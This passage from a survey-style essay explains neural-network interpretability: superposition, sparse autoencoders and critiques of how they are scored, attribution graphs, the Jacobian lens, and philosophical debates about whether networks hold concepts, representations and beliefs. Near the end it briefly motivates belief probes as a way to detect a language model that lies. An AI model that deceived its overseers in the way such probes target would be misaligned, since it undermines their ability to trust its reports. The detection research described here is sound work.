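| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the threshold removes the interference. Two active features are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the squared errors in the three readings add up to about 0.00015 on average, compared with 0.01 if the network instead gave features 1 and 2 a unit each and ignored feature 3. If each feature is active half the time, the overlapping scheme is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.50.

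Superposition of this kind would explain units like the one that responded to cats, cars and bees. In the example, the first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so studying either unit alone would be confusing. Larger layers can hold many more features, because the features' directions can be nearly at right angles and interfere very little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if later layers must read them linearly.

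### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the list. It receives an activation vector x, computes a value z for each entry in its list, and uses these values to rebuild x. Leaving out some constants,

z = max(0, W·x)

x̂ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + ... + z_m·d_m

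where d₁ to d_m are directions of length 1. Together they make up the dictionary, which often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the layer has units. Training adjusts W and the directions to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + ... + z_m)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few entries at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

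The penalty should make the directions meaningful. Suppose feature 2 from the example is active, so x is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction can rebuild x with one entry at value 1. A dictionary of directions along the two axes can also rebuild x perfectly, but it needs two entries, with values 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ instead of λ. The true directions therefore give a smaller penalty in this simple case, but the example doesn't show that training will find them.

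The entries come without names. People named them by hand at first, but the dictionaries soon grew too large for this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate an entry and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model reads the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the entry, and identifies which ones do. Its accuracy is the entry's interpretability score, and guessing would give 0.5.

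To change the model's behaviour, researchers add a multiple of the entry's direction to the activation vector, so that later layers respond as if more of the feature were present. If the feature's name is right, the output should change to match it.

Anthropic published the two best-known studies. In 2023 its researchers split the 512 units in the only hidden layer of a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Another group published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* the same year. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in public use, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strongly amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in answers to unrelated questions,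 which is fairly good evidence that the feature affected behaviour in the way its label suggested.

### Features from random networks

A feature can have a plausible description and a high interpretability score even if it comes from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the features from the random copies were about as easy to describe as those from the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

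The control suggests that the random networks' features come from the words in the input. Any particular word is rare, so it behaves like a feature that is seldom active. If each word has its own fixed vector, then multiplying all the vectors by random weights still leaves a sum of rarely active directions. A sparse autoencoder can find a direction for the word "serendipitous" in this sum, and a language model can easily describe it. The direction tracks something in the input, but the network did not learn it.

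Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each entry, which revealed a difference that the standard scores did not capture. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random copies they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that the trained models' features are as meaningless as those of the random copies. They also mention results where training clearly mattered. Anthropic's 2023 study found much better scores for its trained model than for a random one, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

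A feature that tracks a single word is weak evidence that training produced anything. The evidence is better if the feature responds to many ways of expressing the same idea, though it would still be useful to compare the network with a copy that has random weights.

### Do autoencoders find the right directions?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data whose features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each vector by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions were common and others rare, as features in real models seem to be. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variation in the vectors but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. When every direction was equally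 common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered three directions out of 3,200.

These results show that a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well and still be mostly wrong. One version succeeded under favourable conditions, so the method doesn't always fail. But the rare features it missed in the more realistic test may be the ones people most want to find in a real model.

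Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, while limiting how much the dictionaries could learn. In one version the dictionary's directions were frozen at random values, and in another they could move only a little from random starting points. The second version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. On a test of whether changing the active entries could alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, the second version scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

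This result is not as bad as the word "random" makes it sound, because the dictionary in the second version still had a lot of freedom to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction can do this and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. In the experiment's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The version with completely random directions scored noticeably worse on the test about cities, at 0.57 to 0.62.

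Even those scores are uncomfortably high. Another test finds the single entry that best predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. In some settings, completely random directions did as well as trained ones on this test. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, much as Bullinaria could find a direction for random groups of words. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not rejecting sparse autoencoders.

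Practical tasks might seem a fairer test, because success doesn't depend on whether someone likes a feature's description. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes limited to sparse autoencoder features, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite this as one of several disappointing results.

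The comparison arguably favours probes, because someone who trains a probe for harmful requests already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to suggest features that nobody has thought of. But if harmfulness were among the network's own basic features, a good dictionary should contain an entry for it that works about as well as a probe. The result therefore counts against treating the entries as the network's own concepts, though sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploration.

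### Features that are not single directions

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in circles. A circle puts each day between the days before and after it, whereas a line from Monday to Sunday would put Sunday farthest from Monday, even though they are consecutive days. On the circle, moving two days forward from Saturday corresponds to two sevenths of a turn. Neither of the circle's two dimensions means much without the other.

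A sparse autoencoder might describe the circle with seven separate entries, one for each day. Even if all seven had excellent interpretability scores, the list would leave out how the days are related.

Defenders of the hypothesis can allow features with more than one dimension, and Chris Olah has proposed a broader definition of a linear representation for this reason. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) accepts that some representations aren't perfectly linear but holds that many are close enough to read and change, so practical researchers may not need even the broader definition. Both replies are fair, but accepting either one means giving up the idea that a list of single directions would describe everything.

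A model also doesn't necessarily calculate with a circle found in its activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama uses ordinary base-ten addition for cyclic concepts such as days and months.

### The strong feature hypothesis

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts that networks represent many features as directions. It questions two stronger claims: that networks represent all or nearly all features this way, and that a person could understand each feature by itself. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and people could check that it was safe by searching the catalogue for anything dangerous.

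Some features may be impossible to name by looking at the passages that activate them. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated some internal step, and that count could have its own direction but correspond to nothing in the input or output. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a state does inside a model from what it means. An experiment may establish what the state does while its meaning remains unresolved, and the state may later turn out to have an ordinary human interpretation.

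A larger dictionary can also be a worse explanation. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Each entry would be easy to name, but the dictionary would hide that the model treats colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have an entry for every example in its training data.

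The essay's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without having any state that represents it. A chess player may picture the board, but something must still determine which moves are possible. If this always required another representation, such as a written rule about knights, something would have to read that rule, and so on forever. At some point the system must be built to move knights correctly without reading a rule. Likewise, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it has searched thousands of positions, without any internal state that represents the reason.

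This argument shows that some of a network's knowledge must be in how it works rather than in its activations, but it doesn't show how much. The knowledge that matters most might still pass through readable states, and the author agrees there is good evidence for many such states. He thinks looking for features is a sensible way to find worrying examples but a bad way to prove there are none. That seems right, and it would be a problem for anyone who hopes to prove a model safe by listing its features.

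A commenter on the essay pointed out that current methods can't tell whether the strong claim about directions is false, or true but with some incomprehensible features. The author replied that if there were a true list of features, a large enough autoencoder ought to settle on it, and that he knew of no sign of this even in artificial examples. Korznikov and colleagues have since recovered 99.9% of the directions in an artificial example, but they had put those directions there themselves. They report that on real models the features depend heavily on the autoencoder's settings and random starting weights.

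### Following one answer at a time

A catalogue of features gives little information about how they work together, and superposition makes this hard to find out. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, a later unit that needs only feature 1 would take its input along that feature's direction. This would connect it to feature 1 with strength 1, but also to features 2 and 3 with strength −½, although those two connections serve no purpose in the network. Anthropic's researchers call such connections interference weights. A complete map of the connections in a model with millions of features would be full of them.

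Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain one answer at a time. A feature's contribution to another feature is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If only feature 1 is active, the contributions are 1 × 1 from feature 1 and 0 × (−½) from each of the others, so the useless connections contribute nothing. To draw a graph, researchers take the features active on one prompt, calculate the contributions between them, and keep the largest.

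In 2025 Anthropic used such a graph to study how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model used the Texas features to produce its answer, which finding a Texas feature alone would not have shown.

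The features in these graphs usually come from transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but learns to predict the output of part of the network rather than reconstruct its own input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) claims that the resulting features are easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues haven't tried their frozen dictionaries on transcoders and don't assume that the same problems would appear. Because a transcoder only approximates the original network, a graph can also misrepresent what the network does, so experiments like the one with California remain necessary. A graph for one question about Dallas may not apply to the next question. Extending such graphs to an account of the whole model would bring back the interference weights.

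### Words the model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found features by starting with the words in Claude's vocabulary, rather than training a dictionary and naming its entries afterwards. For each word, they looked in each layer for the direction that makes the model more likely to output it, either immediately or later.

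They did this by calculating how a tiny change in a layer's activation vector h would affect the final layer's vectors, at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts to get a table J for the layer. Multiplying J by the output weights U gives one direction for each word, and

U·J·h

gives, apart from a rescaling step, a score for how strongly the current state favours each word. Averaging matters because it picks out a general readiness to say a word, not its role in a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. They call the states that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. In terms of superposition, these directions would be a small part of the model's full list of features.

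In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such a swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

The directions are derived from their effects on words, so we would expect them to affect words. For a harder test, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's state after requests to "tell me about" various concepts and split the resulting vector for each concept in two. The part in the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variation, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the rest at the same strength succeeded 5% of the time, and this small effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in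 later layers. So a direction can carry most of the information about a concept but have little to do with whether the model mentions it, which is a problem for judging features by how much variation they explain.

The J-space also contains words that the model doesn't go on to say. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. During the copying, "nine" scored highly in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The intermediate results partly address the worry about features with no relation to the input or output, because the method found and named steps of a silent calculation. It would still miss a count that the model would never put into words.

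The lens is also limited to concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can express, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace", from which many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, responded to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and they note that the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while the J-space operates in a single pass through the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the method for outsiders, says that the results neither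 show subjective experience nor rule it out.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and the network clearly uses some of the rest. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. The model used the tense both to continue the passage correctly and to answer a question about when the events took place, but "past" appeared among the top words in the J-space only when they asked the question.

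## What philosophers made of deep networks, 2018 to 2026

The arguments about connectionism had been mostly about whether thought needs symbols and beliefs. When philosophers turned to deep networks, they started with perception and with a much older dispute about how people get general ideas from particular experiences.

### Locke's triangle

Empiricists hold that general ideas come from experience, but every triangle anyone has seen is large or small, equilateral or scalene, and the general idea of a triangle has to cover them all. In 1690 John Locke wrote that this idea must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley made fun of this, since nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume thought that we reason about a particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. But someone who considers only equilateral triangles may conclude that all triangles have equal angles,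 so the mind also needs a way to come up with suitable examples. Hume attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, argued in 2018 that convolutional networks show how a mind could do both things without magic. The network gradually gets rid of irrelevant variation, such as a chair's position or angle, by repeating three steps:

1. A detector compares each small patch of the image with one feature, such as an edge.
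2. The function max(0, z) sets poor matches to zero, so that later layers receive a signal only from patches where the detector found the feature.
3. Pooling takes the largest value from a group of detectors, which keeps the fact that one of them found something and drops which one it was.

In a small example, each image is a row of seven pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light. One detector responds where dark changes to light between neighbouring pixels, and another responds where light changes to dark. Pooling then takes the largest value from either detector among the first three pairs of neighbours, and the largest among the last three.

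| Pixels | Dark-to-light detector | Light-to-dark detector | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0, 1 |

The second and third rows differ in every pixel, but they are the same after pooling because each has an edge on the left. (Many networks pool only over positions, and the next layer combines different kinds of edge.) The next detectors can respond to corners formed by these edges without depending on each edge's exact position, and later ones can respond to figures formed by the corners.

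On this account, the general idea of a triangle is a region of a late layer's activation space, not a picture. Triangles of all kinds end up close together in that space and away from squares. The region contains points for equilateral and scalene triangles but is not itself either kind, which makes sense of Locke's odd phrase. Buckner accordingly defines one format as more abstract than another, for a given range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require a system to ignore. The last column of the table is more abstract than the pixels for finding edges, but it is useless for telling which side is lighter.

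Hume's problem requires going the other way, from the general idea back to examples. Buckner points to a 2015 network that reversed the usual steps to draw chairs from many angles, including chairs halfway between two designs. Pooling makes this harder because it discards information. Given only "1, 0", nobody can tell which of the first three rows it came from. But a real layer has many detectors, and Buckner cites a finding that information about properties such as position and size is most accessible in the deepest layers of some networks. He even suggests that a late layer contains more of this information than anyone can recover from the raw input. That can't be literally true, since the layer's state is computed from the input, but the information may well be easier to use there.

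Buckner thinks this kind of abstraction extends beyond perception. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, received board positions as symbols rather than pictures. It normally combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, but with the search switched off it still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. Go players talk about abstractions such as "influence", which mostly survive rotating the board or shifting a group of stones slightly, so similar detectors might pick them up. Buckner is less confident about number and logical validity. The number of things in a set stays the same under every rearrangement, and it is hard to see how pooling over neighbours could cover all of them.

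He presents all this as one component of intelligence and doesn't claim that networks have concepts in the demanding sense that requires public standards of correctness. He was more ambitious in a later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. According to Words and Objects' *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), the book's two main claims are that suitably built networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental faculties, and that these networks fit what several historical empiricists thought about the mind.

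The mechanism explains how a network could ignore variation, but it does not show that the network ignores the right variation. Whether a figure is a triangle depends on how its sides are arranged. A network that pools too much loses this kind of arrangement and could end up recognising an elephant from scattered patches of skin. Networks that classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant seem to have had this problem, largely because of their training. The training labels also came from people who already knew what elephants and cats were, while Locke wanted to explain how anyone gets such ideas in the first place. DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone and relied more on shape than on texture, is therefore better evidence for Buckner's view than AlexNet is.

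### Concepts that people lack

Freiesleben argues that a network's ability to sort photographs or write sentences does not show that it has the concepts people need for these tasks, or that each concept has its own unit. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might use their overall shape, which defines them. It might instead use other cues that people use, such as shoelaces, reliable cues that people ignore, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters, or coincidences in the data set, such as the background.

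Freiesleben thinks that networks use all of these. Features that transfer to new tasks can't all be accidents, concept activation vectors suggest that some features are human concepts, and adversarial examples suggest that others are not. (Buckner's proposal that some patterns in adversarial images are artefacts would complicate the last point.) Freiesleben guesses that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber those they do. He also takes adversarial examples to show that networks weigh features wrongly. Even if a panda's fur looks slightly like a gibbon's to the network, the animal's shape should outweigh that resemblance.

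His second conclusion is about where concepts are stored. He counts a part of a network as representing a learned concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. Single units do badly by both criteria. The best example units in *Network Dissection* overlapped with their labels by only 30%. In one network, up to 37 different units matched "airplane", while about three quarters of the concepts in the data set matched no unit at all.

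Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. This is doubtful, because removing just a handful of important units from a similar network made it much worse at recognizing single categories. But he is right that no single unit performs the whole function of a concept.

Williams and colleagues recommend asking separately what contents a model represents and which vehicles carry them. Freiesleben's two conclusions each answer one of these questions, and neither conclusion depends on the other. If a network detects dogs with a direction rather than a single unit, that undermines the practice of labeling units but doesn't affect whether the network has a concept of a dog. He challenges researchers to find a network whose units pass both of his tests. Directions in the Othello network come much closer to passing, since they track the state of each square and changing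 them changes the predicted moves.

Passing both tests may still not be enough for having a concept. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) starts from a modest standard that animals can meet. Alex, a parrot, could answer questions about the colour and shape of objects he had never seen. On one account Boge uses, having the concept of a colour requires the ability to represent a second colour and two shapes, and to combine either colour with either shape. Concepts also grow, as when a student who has heard only that epigenetics sounds like genetics later connects it with many other ideas.

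Boge doubts that networks have this flexibility, since training usually adjusts them to do one thing well. He thinks they have functional concept proxies instead. A proxy has all the same effects as a concept within some set of tasks, but not in every task outside it. An automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", because it opens when people approach. Engineers built that proxy in, whereas deep networks develop their own.

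People's concepts also fail in places, which is a difficulty for this view. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and says she has learned the concept of addition to some degree. If a single failure made something a proxy, people would find that many of their concepts were proxies. Boge is more interested in failures that reveal missing connections to other concepts, which is more reasonable, but such connections also come in degrees. The point about training also seems weaker for language models, because predicting the next word well involves a huge variety of tasks. Boge himself expected that systems with several kinds of input might soon make it easier to defend the claim that networks have real concepts.

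Boge's other worry, which doesn't depend on this distinction, is that a network may succeed by tracking something real for which nobody has a concept. Networks that rely on accidents of their data resemble Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners. Boge calls a network that tracks something real but unconceptualized an "Actually Smart Hans". In 2020 the program AlphaFold2 predicted two thirds of the protein structures in a competition about as accurately as experiments could measure them. A staff member at Foldit, a protein-folding game, had already said that AlphaFold2's predecessor improved predictions without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

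In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that were associated with choosing one line of play over another, and kept those that were unfamiliar from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had only four players, and practice or chance could explain some of the improvement.

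For Freiesleben, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. So if the grandmasters can explain what they learned from AlphaZero, those concepts have become human, and the label "non-human" was only temporary. The result also suggests that the gap Boge worries about can shrink. But the grandmasters may have become better at choosing moves without understanding why the moves work, and they may have acquired proxies of their own. It would be useful to test whether they could teach the concepts to another player in words. The researchers also selected concepts that seemed learnable, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people.

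### Do the parts of a network stand for anything?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that scientists who hope to learn about proteins or materials by examining networks that predict them well have no good general reason to expect success. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience, an internal state represents something if it has the right effects on behaviour. In the relational sense, a scientific model represents its target by resembling or corresponding to it.

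Some models correspond to their targets in much more detail than others. In a formula that predicts income from age and years of schooling, nearly every term stands for something definite. At the other extreme, physicists have modelled fluids as points that move around a grid in discrete steps. The model gives the right large-scale flow, but real water has no grid, so taking the grid literally would lead to false conclusions about water. Duede thinks deep networks are more like the fluid model. The network as a whole represents its target, and its inputs and outputs stand for definite things because people chose them to. But we aren't entitled to assume that its hidden units, layers or weights stand for separate aspects of the target.

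One of Duede's arguments is against Buckner and others who describe networks as building complex concepts from simpler ones. Each layer applies a function to the previous layer's results, but he says combining functions isn't the same as combining meanings. For example, researchers examined a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material. They concluded that its first layer had learned to group chemical elements much as the periodic table does and that its later layers represented interactions between elements. Duede objects that this interpretation assumes the layers have such contents, which is what the researchers need to show.

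He also argues that if every unit in a distributed code helps to represent everything, then retraining the network or altering a single weight will change what each unit contributes. What a particular unit stands for would therefore be largely an accident.

This is a good argument against interpreting units, but Laakso and Cottrell had shown that networks can differ unit by unit and still arrange their inputs in similar ways. Duede also draws his evidence mostly from adversarial examples and from maps of which pixels matter to an answer. Experiments that change an internal state and check a predicted effect are more convincing, and the Othello network seems a clear exception to his general claim. The network that predicted planetary orbits, apparently without learning Newton's law, supports it. We apparently have to check each network separately, which is hardest when scientists use a network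 to study something they don't yet understand.

### Dropping the language of representation

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, want researchers to stop describing networks in terms of internal representations. They reject the idea that a network works like a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, with internal symbols that stand for things in the world. The person who sets up a Turing machine decides what each symbol means. Nobody does this for a network's hidden units, so researchers who describe networks this way have to assume that the network invented its own symbols. Beckmann and colleagues think this assumption comes from a philosophical picture of the mind and has little support from technical results.

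Engineers might object that they use representations all the time. They take the activation vector that one network produces for a photograph and use it in place of the photograph for another task. Beckmann and colleagues reply that the vector corresponds to one photograph rather than to a general property, that it is a representation only for the engineer, and that one can't recover the photograph perfectly from it. The last point doesn't prove much, because a representation can leave out detail, as a map does. The point about the engineer is stronger, but it doesn't cover states that the network's own later layers use.

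Beckmann and colleagues propose thinking of networks as having something like habits. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a philosopher who studied the structure of lived experience, discussed a blind man with a cane. Once the man is used to the cane, he feels objects at its tip, without having to work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand and then infer the object's shape. Beckmann and colleagues compare this kind of learning to training, which gradually changes a network's weights without storing each example separately. They point out that upside-down faces look monstrous to people, and that a network trained on upright faces fails on inverted ones. They argue that if the network had translated the face into symbols, it could immediately undo the rotation.

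The comparison with habits is helpful and fits Dennett's point that a system can know something without representing it. But the argument about faces counts only against symbols that apply regardless of orientation, because a network with a distributed representation of upright faces would also fail on inverted ones. People who study directions in activation space mostly don't believe in Turing-machine symbols, so they can accept much of the criticism and continue their work.

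### Which disagreements are about words?

Buckner, Freiesleben and Duede disagree with their critics largely about facts, because the results of every possible experiment on a network would settle whether its layers ignore the right kind of variation, whether its features correspond to units or directions, and whether it tracks anything that people have no concept for.

Boge and Freiesleben could agree on every task that a network can and can't do and still disagree about whether it has a proxy for a concept or has partly learned the concept. Their disagreement would mainly be about how to use the word "concept". Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues could accept that editing the Othello network's board directions changes its moves, and still call this a change of habit. But the word "representation" is more useful here, because someone who knows which square a direction stands for can predict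 what the edit will do.

Other disputes are harder to classify. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a network's state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might be the inputs that activate the state, its effects, the training examples, or its relations to other states. Two people could know exactly how a network responds to a toy cat and still disagree about whether the response is a mistake. Running the network again wouldn't settle their disagreement, but it isn't just about words either, because an engineer who wants to reduce the network's mistakes has to know which responses are mistakes.

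### From concepts to propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks researchers to look inside AI systems for propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and for the systems' attitudes to them. Unlike a category such as "triangle" or "sweater", a proposition is true or false. The attitude matters because, as Williams and colleagues note, believing that the house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire.

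Chalmers proposes a challenge called thought logging, which is to use the facts about a system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to list as many of its beliefs, desires and similar attitudes as possible over time. A thought logger could also record which internal mechanism was responsible for each one. He says thought logging is far from trivial. Even for people, we have only partial methods, which mostly rely on behaviour.

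A thought logger would need more than a list of active features. Suppose a network has directions for John, Mary and loving, and adds up whichever ones apply. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same total, so the logger could report that the network was representing John, Mary and love, but not who loved whom. Smolensky's patterns avoid this problem, but somebody has to show that an actual network does something similar.

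A probe can't easily show that a network combines separate pieces of information itself, because the probe might be combining them. An intervention would be better evidence. One could run a network on "John loves Mary", change only the part of its state that supposedly assigns the roles, and ask who loves whom. If the answer reverses but the network still answers questions about John alone or Mary alone as before, the network probably combines the pieces itself.

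The Othello network is a borderline case. It has a state for whether a particular square holds one of the current player's discs, and it uses this state to choose moves. Since what the state encodes can be true or false, it counts as a proposition by a loose standard. But most philosophers think of propositions as having parts, and the network may have learned a separate direction for every square, with no shared component that means "mine". The published edits don't settle this. One could test it by fitting a general "mine" direction on half the squares and seeing whether it also works on the other half, much as the parrot had to apply familiar colours to unfamiliar objects.

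### When is a state a belief?

A network might encode a proposition without believing it. Several researchers have trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true, and some described what the probes detected as the model's beliefs. According to Williams and colleagues, Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein questioned this because the probes generalised poorly and nobody had shown that the model used what they detected.

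Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as a representation of belief. Accuracy requires the state to be generally right about things we would expect the model to know. Coherence requires it to be consistent, so that a sentence and its negation are not both represented as very likely. Uniformity requires the same way of representing truth to work for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry. Use, which is close to one of Harding's conditions, requires the state to affect what the model does in a way that suits the state's content.

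None of these is enough by itself. Suppose a state gives a probability of 1 to every sentence without the word "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Its probabilities for "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain" add up to 1, as they should, but it gives the 1 to the false sentence. The state is coherent about such pairs but has nothing to do with truth. Accuracy can also mislead, because a state that tracks what most people would say will look like knowledge until someone tests it on a popular misconception. Uniformity helps with this problem of generalisation, since a state that works across many subjects is a better guide to what the model believes about a new one.

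Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity and coherence as matters of degree, and according to Williams and colleagues, they say the same of belief in general. The more fully a state meets the conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. Where belief begins is therefore partly a choice of words, but experiments are still needed to determine whether a given state is coherent or used. Herrmann and Levinstein's criticism has already influenced such experiments. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new data sets to address the poor generalisation and intervened on the states to check that they affected the model's answers.

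A different objection is that beliefs may not require internal representations. On some accounts, a person believes that a shop is open if she behaves as though it is in enough circumstances, whatever is going on in her head. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge such accounts but deliberately look for internal representations instead. Their approach makes particular sense for detecting lies, because a liar's outward behaviour can't be trusted. A lie must also be an assertion that the speaker doesn't believe, so a probe that only detects false sentences would wrongly flag a model that was writing fiction or playing a role.

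Meeting all four conditions still wouldn't answer Ramsey, Stich and Garon's question of whether one belief can have an effect while another has none. A model might have both of Inspector Clouseau's beliefs, about the hotel and the train, and conclude that the butler is lying. To find out which belief it relied on, researchers would have to change the part of the model's state that represents one belief, leave the other alone, and see whether the model still reached the same conclusion.
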